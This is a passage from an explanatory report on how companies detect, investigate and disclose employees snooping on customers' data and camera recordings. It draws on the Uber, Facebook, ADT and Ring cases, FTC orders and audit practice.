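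Uber built an automated monitoring system the following month but, according to the complaint, did not design or staff it to cope with thousands of employees and contractors. It abandoned the system in about August 2015 and started on a replacement. From then until May 2016, it did not follow up promptly on automated alerts about possible misuse. For roughly the first six months of that period, Uber monitored access only to the accounts of executives and other prominent insiders. It relied on employees to notice and report colleagues who misused anyone else's account.

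Uber settled the case, and the FTC later gave final approval. The monitoring charge was for deception, because Uber allegedly did not do the monitoring it had promised. Ring made a similar promise in 2020 when it claimed that it "logs and monitors all access."

A company that makes such a promise should be able to show how many alerts its system produced in any month, how many a person examined, and how long that took. At Uber, anyone checking the last two numbers would probably have noticed the lapse within weeks.

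### What staff look up and how companies find out

Facebook fired 52 people between January 2014 and August 2015 for exploiting users' data for personal reasons, the largest published count of dismissals for this kind of misuse. The figure appears in HSJ Chronicle's *Facebook in the crosshairs, again*, an article about the 2021 book *An Ugly Truth* by Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang. Most of the engineers involved were men who had looked up women they were interested in. One used the data to find a woman who had left their hotel room after an argument on holiday. Another looked up a woman who had stopped answering his messages after a date, and could see her private conversations, deleted photographs and current location.

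In September 2015, Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, raised the problem of employees abusing their access to users' private data with Mark Zuckerberg. More than 16,000 employees had access at the time. Stamos said abuse occurred "nearly every month" and proposed limiting access to fewer than 5,000 employees. According to Fox Business' *Facebook reportedly fired 52 employees who were caught spying on users*, he also warned that hundreds of other cases might have gone unnoticed. Facebook said it had fired everyone it caught and had strengthened its detection since 2015.

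In 2018 Facebook fired a security engineer accused of using his access to stalk women. According to The Washington Times (2018), the company learned of the accusation after Jackie Stokes, who ran a security firm, tweeted about it. Fortune (2018) reported that Stokes had worked out where the man was employed by comparing his Tinder photograph with his other online profiles. Facebook said at the time that it had "strict technical controls" on access. If the accusation was correct, Facebook had not detected the misuse through those controls before Stokes tweeted about it.

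The evidence about Snapchat is thinner. In 2019 two former employees told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that several people at Snap, Snapchat's parent company, had spied on users some years earlier. One of them said it had happened "a few times". A former employee also thought that SnapLion, a tool for looking up users' data, had once kept inadequate logs. Motherboard could not establish which tool the spies had used, so it is unclear whether better SnapLion logs would have caught them. Snap said it now monitors access and immediately dismisses anyone it catches misusing it.

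New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, said in July 2026 that employee snooping made up 25% of reported privacy breaches and that he believed the true figure was significantly higher, according to Human Resources Director's *Privacy Commissioner flags lack of systems to stop 'creepy' employee snooping* (2026). In a March speech, he had put "unauthorised sharing or employee browsing" at 28% for the reporting year to date, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Privacy commissioner lists expectations for those facing ‘super-charged’ cyber threat landscape* (2026). The March category was broader, so the two figures do not show a decline.

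These percentages are shares of reported breaches across all kinds of organisations. They do not measure how many employees snoop, or how device makers compare with hospitals and banks. A company that keeps no logs will also detect and report fewer cases, so a rising share could partly reflect better detection.

Inland Revenue provides the clearest evidence that reviewing access logs detects misuse. Its integrity team monitors the taxpayer database and found that 11 employees had opened the same man's account with no visible business reason. Human Resources Director's *Four-minute taxpayer account snoop costs Inland Revenue worker her job* (2026) describes one of them, whose team leader had forwarded an email saying that the complaints team was handling this taxpayer. She searched for his account one minute later, opened his notes and messages, and left after four minutes. She told nobody,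 but the system's records showed which pages she had viewed.

This case was easy to detect, however, because the team knew which account to check and when staff were likely to look at it, so it could list everyone who had opened it. Finding one employee who is stalking a customer is much harder when there are a million accounts to check. Inland Revenue could also have avoided much of the problem by restricting the account to the complaints team before telling staff about it. The Australian regulator ordered American Express to build this kind of restriction for individual customers.

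### Choosing which accesses to question

Nobody can read 20,000 log entries a day, so software has to pick out the ones a person should review. Four complementary checks can do this.

**Matching accesses to tickets.** The software flags a log entry unless it finds a ticket that was open at the time, assigned to the employee, and about the same account and recording dates. The dates matter because an agent handling a neighbour's complaint about Tuesday could otherwise use that ticket to watch her recordings from Saturday night. If the company already requires a ticket before a clip will open, this check should flag almost nothing, and any flagged access may mean that someone has bypassed the requirement.

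American Express also checked for staff who opened customers' personal information without a corresponding call, but the check did not cover the team of the employee in the Australian case. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin advises companies to ask whether their monitoring covers every team with access to sensitive information.

The software checks whether the employee may know the customer. Colleagues are the easiest to find, because the company can match its staff list against customers' email addresses and phone numbers. This check would have flagged the Ring employee who watched a co-worker's recordings in January 2018. A shared address or an emergency contact can identify some relatives, but matching by surname will produce many false matches for employees with common names such as Smith.

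Public figures need a separate list, which should be short and available to few people. Former partners were the targets in some of the worst cases, but they are harder to identify because an employer usually has no record of whom its staff have dated. The software can instead look for repeated access, for example by flagging anyone who opens recordings from the same home on three different days without a ticket.

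Comparing employees in the same role can help detect misuse. SC Media's *Council worker sentenced for accessing sensitive family records* (2026) describes an employee of Herefordshire Council in England who opened about 490 records in four days, an average of more than 120 a day, and downloaded 94 documents. The people he looked up included relatives and acquaintances. If his colleagues usually opened about 30 records a day, a comparison would have flagged him on the first day.

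Counting the accounts each employee views is a poor way to detect stalking, because a man who watches one woman's doorbell camera every evening adds only one account to his total. The company should therefore also compare how often employees replay clips, open indoor cameras or watch outside their shifts. But comparing employees with their teammates fails if the whole team misbehaves, because the team's average then makes improper viewing look normal.

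A reviewer takes a small random sample of sessions, reads the log and ticket for each, and decides whether the access made sense. The reviewer should open the recording only if the log and ticket leave real doubt, because opening it exposes the customer to another stranger.

If the company samples 1% of sessions, someone who misuses access once has a 1% chance of having that session selected. For someone who does it 200 times, the chance that at least one of those sessions is selected is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting repeated misuse than single incidents. The Australian regulator refused to accept it as a substitute for a complete log. However, sampling can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to write a rule for.

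### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if misuse is rare. Suppose 5,000 employees have access to recordings and five of them are misusing it. A detector that flags 90% of misusers and 1% of everyone else would flag, on average, about 50 innocent employees and four or five misusers.

On average it catches 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 of the five. It also flags 0.01 × 4,995, or about 50, of the innocent staff. The share of alerts that are real is:

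4.5 / (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8%

About 11 out of 12 flagged employees would be innocent. In this example, the company then adds ticket matching, which clears most of the innocent staff and cuts the rate of false flags to 0.05%.

| | Detector alone | With ticket matching |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent staff flagged | 1% | 0.05% |
| People correctly flagged | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| People wrongly flagged | About 50 | About 2.5 |
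| Share of alerts that are real | About 8% | About 64% |

Raising the detector's catch rate would help far less. If it caught all five people but still wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct.

The calculation assumes that ticket matching never clears a guilty person. If two of the five always have a plausible ticket as cover, the system will catch 2.7 people on average instead of 4.5, and about half of its alerts will be real. The alerts would still look fairly reliable, so investigators might not realise how many people they were missing, though random sampling is one way to find out.

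The number of false alerts also depends on how often the detector runs. If it wrongly flags 1% of 5,000 staff every day, investigators get 50 false alerts a day. At half an hour each, these would occupy about three people full time, and they would rarely find anything. They would probably start skimming the alerts, and a manager looking for savings might cut the team. Ticket matching would reduce the time spent on false alerts from 25 hours a day to about 75 minutes.

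Five in 5,000 is an invented figure, but we can roughly compare it with Facebook's dismissals. Facebook dismissed 52 people in 20 months. If about 16,000 employees had access throughout, that is roughly one in 300, counting only those Facebook caught. At the same rate, a company with 5,000 staff would have about 16 people misusing access. Even then, only about 23% of the first detector's alerts would be real.

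### Treating reports from colleagues as a control

Colleagues can notice things that no log contains, such as a coworker mentioning what his former girlfriend wore at home the night before. At Ring, misuse that monitoring should have detected came to light mostly through colleagues' reports, and the supervisor who received the first report initially dismissed it. A company should therefore design its reporting system as carefully as its software.

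Staff need a way to report misuse without going through their own manager, who may be responsible for it or friends with the person who is. It should accept anonymous reports and be open to contractors as well as employees. The company should promise not to punish anyone for an honest report, and should check a year later whether the reporter's ratings or shifts have suffered. This promise matters more in the United States, where the law may not protect someone who warns about excessive access, judging by the WhatsApp lawsuit.

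Supervisors should not have to decide whether misuse has happened. They need a short list of things to pass on the same day, such as:

- an employee opened a recording of someone they know;
- an employee opened recordings with no task that required it;
- a clip appeared outside the viewing tool;
- someone asked a colleague to look up a customer or lend a login.

The supervisor should send the report to the investigators without first confronting the employee, who might have an innocent explanation but might also destroy evidence. The company can test this by giving a few supervisors a staged report each year and checking whether it reaches the investigators.

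Some staff will need to report themselves. The Inland Revenue worker who spent four minutes in the account said she had confused the man with another customer. She realised her mistake when her team leader told a meeting that he hoped nobody had opened the account. She was too embarrassed and scared to speak up in front of her colleagues, and she did not mention it in a one-to-one meeting afterwards. Inland Revenue dismissed her, although her union had asked it not to.

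A viewing tool could include a button marked "opened by mistake", which closes the clip and adds a note to the log. Staff will use it only if the company promises not to fire them for a genuine mistake reported the same day. An employee might press it to excuse deliberate snooping, so the company should also check how often each person uses it and for whose recordings.

Outsiders may also pressure employees to misuse data, and Webster warned that they increasingly use bribery, blackmail and threats to do so. Checks for personal connections will not catch this, because the customer may be a stranger to the employee. The reporting channel should let employees ask for help before they have done anything wrong.

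Customers can also report misuse, as the American Express case shows, but most never get such an obvious clue. A camera app could show them each time staff opened their recordings, and why. A customer who sees "support, Tuesday 9.14 p.m." knows better than any detection system whether she had asked for help.

### Whether monitoring intrudes too much on staff

Staff can reasonably object to this monitoring. A detailed log shows when they take breaks and how fast they work, and a manager could use it to push them harder or build a case against someone he dislikes. Because of false alerts, some staff will also have to explain themselves to an investigator for doing their jobs. Staff have privacy rights too. *How Can I Manage My Employees’ Internet And Email Usage*, a page by the law firm LegalVision, advises New Zealand employers to intrude on employees' privacy as little as possible when they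 manage internet and email use.

The privacy objection is weak against logging access to recordings, because an employee has little claim to secrecy about which recordings of strangers in their bedrooms he watched at work. The log can also protect him by showing that he did not open a clip he is accused of watching. American Express's logs were too incomplete to establish how often the employee in that case had looked, and they could not have cleared an innocent employee either.

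The objection that monitoring invades employees' privacy is much stronger when the monitoring goes beyond the recordings. Reading employees' private messages or filming them at home through their webcams would reveal a great deal about them and add little to a good log of who opened which recordings. Checks for personal connections between employees and customers fall in between. To look for former partners, a company would have to collect information about its employees' love lives, which would be intrusive and probably incomplete. It can instead ask staff to declare any customer whose recordings they should not handle, without giving a reason, and then block their access to that account.

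Companies should rely on ticket matching before other automated checks. It is the least intrusive because it uses only work records, and it also prevents the most false accusations. Companies can limit the remaining intrusion by barring managers from using the logs to measure productivity, and by replacing employees' names with codes until an investigator has ruled out an obvious work reason for the access.

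Secret monitoring would be harder to defend and would deter fewer people. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner says in its guidance that people behave appropriately if they know their employer will catch them. Staff should therefore know what the company logs, who reads the logs and what kinds of access will lead to questions. The company can keep the exact thresholds secret, because an employee who knows that viewing a home's recordings a third time triggers an alert may stop at two.

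## Investigating misuse, notifying customers and checking the controls

When monitoring flags an employee who may have spied on customers, the company still has to establish what he did, revoke his access and tell any customers he watched. Companies rarely describe how they handle this. One of the most detailed public records concerns ADT, the American home security company whose technician added himself to customers' camera accounts. The details are public because prosecutors and several customers took the matter to court.

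### The ADT case

Telesforo Aviles serviced ADT's security systems in homes around Dallas. Customers controlled their alarms, locks and cameras through an app called ADT Pulse, which let several people log in to the same account. Aviles routinely added his own email address to customers' accounts, against company policy. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, in *ADT Technician Sentenced for Hacking Home Security Footage* (2021), he sometimes told customers he needed temporary access to test the system, and other times added himself without telling them. He noted which homes had attractive women, then logged in to watch them.

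He admitted accessing roughly 200 accounts more than 9,600 times over four and a half years, or about six times a day. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud in January 2021, and that June a judge sentenced him to 52 months in prison, out of a maximum of 60.

In a later civil case, *Doty v. ADT, LLC* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida put the period at seven years and the number of accounts at 216 or more. ADT counted 220 affected customers. The guilty plea may give a shorter period because a plea covers only what the defendant admits.

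The figure of 9,600 is the number of times Aviles entered customers' accounts, not the number of videos he watched. In December 2019 he added himself to the account of a customer, Shana Doty, and entered it at least 45 times in 12 days. ADT's logs showed no live viewing on those days, but it remained unknown whether he watched her stored video.

ADT learned about Aviles in March 2020, when a customer called about an unauthorised email address on his account. FakhrHosseini points out in *The people who were never supposed to be there* that neither ADT nor Ring found its case through its own monitoring. One of the lawsuits against ADT alleged that the company did not alert customers when someone added an email address to their accounts. Such an alert would probably have exposed Aviles much earlier, at least in the homes where he had not told customers he was adding his address.

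### What to do after a suspected case

A company that suspects an employee of misuse should take these steps, roughly in this order:

1. Suspend the employee's access to recordings by every route.
2. Save copies of the logs and secure the employee's work computer.
3. List every recording the employee opened and every copy he made.
4. Check whether anyone else has used the same route.
5. Tell the affected customers.
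6. Decide on discipline, and refer possible crimes to the police.
7. Close the route and test that it is closed.

The company should take the first two steps within the same hour. If the employee might be able to alter the logs, the company should copy them first, because a suspension will alert him.

Disabling a staff login may not be enough. Aviles watched customers through their own accounts, so he could have kept watching from home after ADT dismissed him. ADT also had to remove his email address from each account. At this stage, the company should suspend only the employee's access and keep them on full pay, because many alerts have innocent explanations.

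Investigators should start with the employee and check every account he accessed. If ADT had looked only at the account of the customer who called, it would have found one victim instead of 220. The search should go back as far as the logs do and cover exports, email attachments and chat messages as well as viewing. A company cannot search an employee's personal phone, but police may be able to get a warrant, so the company should call them early if it suspects that he kept copies.

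Sometimes the logs will not show whether the employee opened the recordings, as with Doty's stored video. The company should then assume that the employee did, and tell the customer that it cannot be sure.

The fourth step can be quick. SDM's *ADT Facing Lawsuits After Employee Caught Spying on Customers for 7 Years* reported that ADT later reviewed all of its customer accounts. A simple search for email addresses that appeared on several unrelated accounts would have found Aviles, but also innocent people, such as a woman who looks after cameras for two elderly relatives. The search would miss an employee who used a different address each time. To catch him, the company could look for users added to an account within a day of a technician's visit.

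Before disciplining anyone, the company should hear the employee's explanation. If the company confirms that he spied deliberately, letting him resign quietly is a poor choice, because he can apply for the same job at another camera company. BuzzFeed News reported that Aviles could not take any job that gave him access to video security systems while he awaited sentencing, but a private employer cannot impose a condition like that.

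ADT said it had introduced "technical and procedural solutions" but did not describe them. A good fix for this route would require the account holder to approve each new user on her own phone. In *ADT Technician Pleads Guilty to Hacking Home Security Footage* (2021), the FBI advised people to review the authorised users on their devices. That is sensible, but many customers will never check, and the company can search every account at once.

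A tester should then try to repeat what the employee did. The FTC order against Ring requires new penetration tests after any incident large enough to report. In these tests, people try to break through the access controls. Ring must finish the tests within 30 days of completing its response or 60 days of the incident, whichever comes first.

### Telling the customers

ADT began contacting the 220 affected customers in April 2020 and eventually contacted them all. Several alleged in lawsuits that it tried to get them to sign confidentiality agreements at the same time. One said that ADT offered her $2,500, along with credit for monitoring and upgraded equipment, and raised the offer to $50,000 when she refused. ADT replied that it had apologised and addressed each customer's concerns individually, because the abuse had affected each differently.

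In January 2021, ADT said it had resolved the concerns of most of the 220 customers. Doty's side later said in a filing that 129 of 216 customers had rejected the company's settlement offer, according to Edwards (2021). Both statements could be true if some customers rejected the first offer and accepted a better one.

ADT also tried to keep the disputes out of court. Its contracts required arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge and jury. In *Preddy v. ADT, LLC* (2020), Aviles had accessed the system in a customer's home 73 times. The Florida court sent the customer's daughter to arbitration even though only her mother had signed the contract. In Texas, a family sued ADT in state court for more than $1 million, and ADT went to federal court to force them into arbitration. A judge dismissed ADT's case, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit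 revived it in *ADT v. Richmond* (2021), without deciding whether the arbitration agreement was valid.

In Doty's case, ADT argued that its contract capped damages at $500, but the Florida judge refused to throw out the whole case. He had already held that the contract implied that the system would be secure from intrusion by ADT's own employees.

A company should tell a victim the facts before it discusses money, even if an early settlement would pay her quickly and spare her publicity. A woman who has just learned that a stranger watched her bedroom is in no position to decide what her silence is worth, particularly if the company has not yet told her what he saw. Any settlement should leave her free to talk to the police, a regulator and the people she lives with.

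The notice should be specific enough for a customer to work out who was in the house and what the employee might have seen. For example, it could read, "On 14 evenings in March, an employee with no work reason opened recordings from your hall camera; our logs show no downloads." If the employee knows the customer, the notice should include that too, because she may be in danger. It should also invite her to tell the rest of the household, who may not have been notified. ADT, for example, told Preddy's mother because Preddy was not the account holder.

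### Whether one victim would be told

If an employee of a company like Ring watches one woman's bedroom recordings for a month and the company finds out, where she lives largely determines whether the law requires anyone to tell her.

In Europe, the GDPR treats unauthorised access to personal data as a breach, even if it affects only one person. Under Article 33, the company must report a breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The company can send the details in stages if some are not yet available. If the risk to the affected person is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell that person too.

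| | Ring order | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report to the regulator | Unauthorised access to recordings from ten or more accounts, or a legal duty to notify a government body | Any breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk |
| Deadline | A reasonable time, and no more than ten days after Ring notifies another agency or decides that it need not | 72 hours after the company becomes aware, where feasible |
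| Duty to tell the victim | None in the order's incident rules | Yes, if the risk to her is high |
| One employee watches one woman's bedroom | Ring probably has to tell nobody | The company should tell both the regulator and the woman |

The employee had authority to open recordings only for his work, so a company would have a weak argument if it claimed that the GDPR does not apply because he used a valid login and broke no security measure. Article 34 excuses a company from telling people if it has since removed the high risk to them, but dismissing the employee does not remove that risk, because he still knows what he saw and may have kept copies.

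The second trigger in the Ring order depends on other laws, which are unlikely to help the woman in this example. Most American state breach laws cover only listed kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers and bank details, and the lists don't usually include video of someone's home. In 2026 an intruder got into ADT's customer records, and ADT's *Important Notice About Your Personal Information* told customers that the data was limited to names, phone numbers and addresses, plus birth dates and partial Social Security numbers for a few. Customers may therefore get a formal notice about their phone numbers but have no clear right to learn that an employee watched them undress.

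A threshold of ten accounts can also exempt companies from reporting because their logs are poor. The order counts accounts that Ring reasonably believes someone accessed, so it does not require proof. But if an employee opened 30 accounts and investigators find only eight because the logs are incomplete, the company does not have to report the incident.

Some people would rather not know, and the woman may have moved on and could be frightened for years by the news. That is a fair reason not to notify her on suspicion alone, or when an agent opened the wrong clip for three seconds and reported it. It is a much weaker reason once the company has confirmed deliberate spying, because only she can judge whether she needs to change her locks, call the police or take the camera down. A company outside Europe should make it its own policy to notify customers in such cases even if there is only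 one victim.

### What outside assessors do

Customers cannot inspect a company's access controls, so they depend on others to do it. Neither of the first two independent assessments of Ring's programme under the FTC order appears to be public. The first covered the year to June 2024, and the second covered the two years to June 2026, with a deadline in August 2026.

The assessor must determine whether Ring maintained the programme throughout the period, identify gaps, and report whether Ring has fixed the gaps found in earlier assessments. Besides the yearly penetration tests, Ring has to test its networks for known weaknesses every four months. These tests are narrower than the assessment. A tester can show that a support agent's login opens recordings it should not, but will not discover that a manager has stopped reading the alerts.

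Companies that are not under an order often offer a *SOC 2 report* instead. An accounting firm writes it under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company's management describes its system and controls and states that the description is accurate. The accountants then test the controls and give an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Only a Type 2 report is much use for judging staff access, because access limits tend to weaken over time.

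Even a clean Type 2 report covers only the systems the company chooses, and it may exclude a contractor that labels clips. Security is the only compulsory subject, so the report may also omit privacy. A camera maker's report could therefore cover its main video store but not its transcript database or the labelling firm. Readers should first check the description of the system, then the list of exceptions, where the accountants record the tests that a control failed.

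### The dispute over Facebook's assessments

Critics argue that such examinations rely too heavily on what the company's managers say. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, examined the assessments the FTC required of Google and Facebook and concluded that they were probably SOC 2 reports. She found that Google's assessment covered only seven points, such as whether it had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. A security expert she quotes compares the method to letting a company design its own high-jump bar and then certifying that it cleared it. Another says that an assessor checks that the company has a rule against weak passwords, while an auditor tests the rule by trying to set one.

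The main evidence comes from Facebook. Its 2011 settlement with the FTC required an outside assessment every two years, and Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to do it, according to the Daily Herald. PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (Ortutay, 2018) reported that the assessment found no problems. Yet Facebook had learned in late 2015 that an app developer had sold data on millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy (Engadget, *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017*, 2018).

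This is strong evidence that an assessment can be clean despite a serious failure, but it is less clear why PwC missed the failure. The app had collected the data in 2014, before the assessment period began. The Jersey Evening Post noted that the published report is heavily redacted and does not show whether Facebook told PwC about the leak. PwC declined to comment.

Letters from both companies suggest that PwC did more than take managers at their word. Facebook (2015) told the FTC that its privacy programme consisted of nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, and PwC said that it had tested controls itself. The greater weakness was that Facebook had written the assertions PwC was testing against. The scope was also narrow. FTC staff complained that the 2015 report did not show whether and how Facebook had dealt with the effect of its acquisitions on privacy, according to emails obtained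 by EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group. PwC answered that it had left out businesses that Facebook owned but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. It addressed this answer to Facebook, "our client", which passed it on to the FTC.

The FTC responded to such criticism by rewriting its orders. Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, explained the changes in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (Smith, 2020). Orders now list specific safeguards, so the company no longer sets the whole standard itself. Assessors must base their conclusions on evidence such as independent samples, interviews and documents, and must give the FTC their papers on request. The FTC can also reject an assessor who does poor work.

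The Ring order follows this model. The assessor may not base any finding primarily on managers' assertions, and must state how many hours each team member worked. These rules would have made a report like Google's seven points hard to defend. Because Ring cannot decide for itself that logging each viewing is unnecessary, the assessor also has a fixed requirement to test.

The order does not address all of the criticism. Ring still selects and pays the assessor, who may want to be hired again, although the FTC must approve the choice. Smith said that companies would have to present their security programmes to the board every year, but Ring has to present its own only to the senior officer responsible for it. Ring's chief executive must certify each year that the company has complied and that he knows of no undisclosed material breach, but he can do this honestly while unaware of a problem.

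The new rules are clearly better on paper. Whether they find more misuse is impossible to judge from outside while the assessments stay private.

### What an evaluator should ask for

An evaluator, such as an assessor, a large customer or a regulator, should ask for records that the company would already have if its controls worked. The answers below are invented.

| Request | A convincing answer | A bad answer |
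|---|---|---|
| How many people can open a customer's recording today? | "212", with a dated export from the permission system that lists employees and contractors by role | "Only a very small number" |
| What did the last access review change? | "On 3 November managers removed 41 permissions, and all had stopped working by the next day" | "Managers confirmed that everyone still needs access" |
| Can we trace accesses that we choose from the log? | A ticket, an approval and a job role for each one | Five examples that the company picked |
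| What happened to last month's alerts? | The number raised, examined and still open, with the time each took | "We monitor all access" |
| How did you handle your last case of misuse? | A dated file, from the first report to the repair | "We have never had one", from a company with incomplete logs |
| Do any employees' email addresses appear on customers' accounts? | The results of a recent search, with an explanation for each match | "Our policy forbids it" |
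| What did the last penetration test cover? | Attempts to open recordings from a support agent's login | Attacks from the internet only |

The traced sample reveals more than any other request because it tests the log, the tickets and the permissions together. Suppose the evaluator picks an entry in which agent 4127 played a clip for 105 seconds. The company should be able to show that a customer called that day about missed visitor alerts, that the system assigned the ticket to this agent, and that the customer approved this clip before she opened it. The entry also records that she then tried to download the clip. The evaluator should ask whether the tool blocked her and whether anyone asked her why she tried. If the ticket is in order but nobody noticed the attempted download, the company's access limits work better than its monitoring.

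Evaluators should choose the entries at random from the full log. If they trace 300 and find a good reason for every one, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accesses lack one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. That is reassuring about ordinary practice, but at a company whose staff open 20,000 clips a day, 1% would still be 200 clips a day. The sample also misses any access that was never logged, so evaluators should ask to see the company's comparison of released files with log entries.

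A company should not give customers' names to an evaluator or publish its alert thresholds. It can replace the names with codes and let the evaluator read the records on the company's premises. A small company may reasonably need a day to count permissions across several systems, but if it needs a month, it probably has no list of who can open what.

A company can tell anyone who asks how many people have access without revealing anything about any customer. Ring told senators in January 2020 that three employees could open customers' videos without consent. The notice that the FTC order required Ring to send customers in 2023 said only that "a very small number" of employees could access videos.
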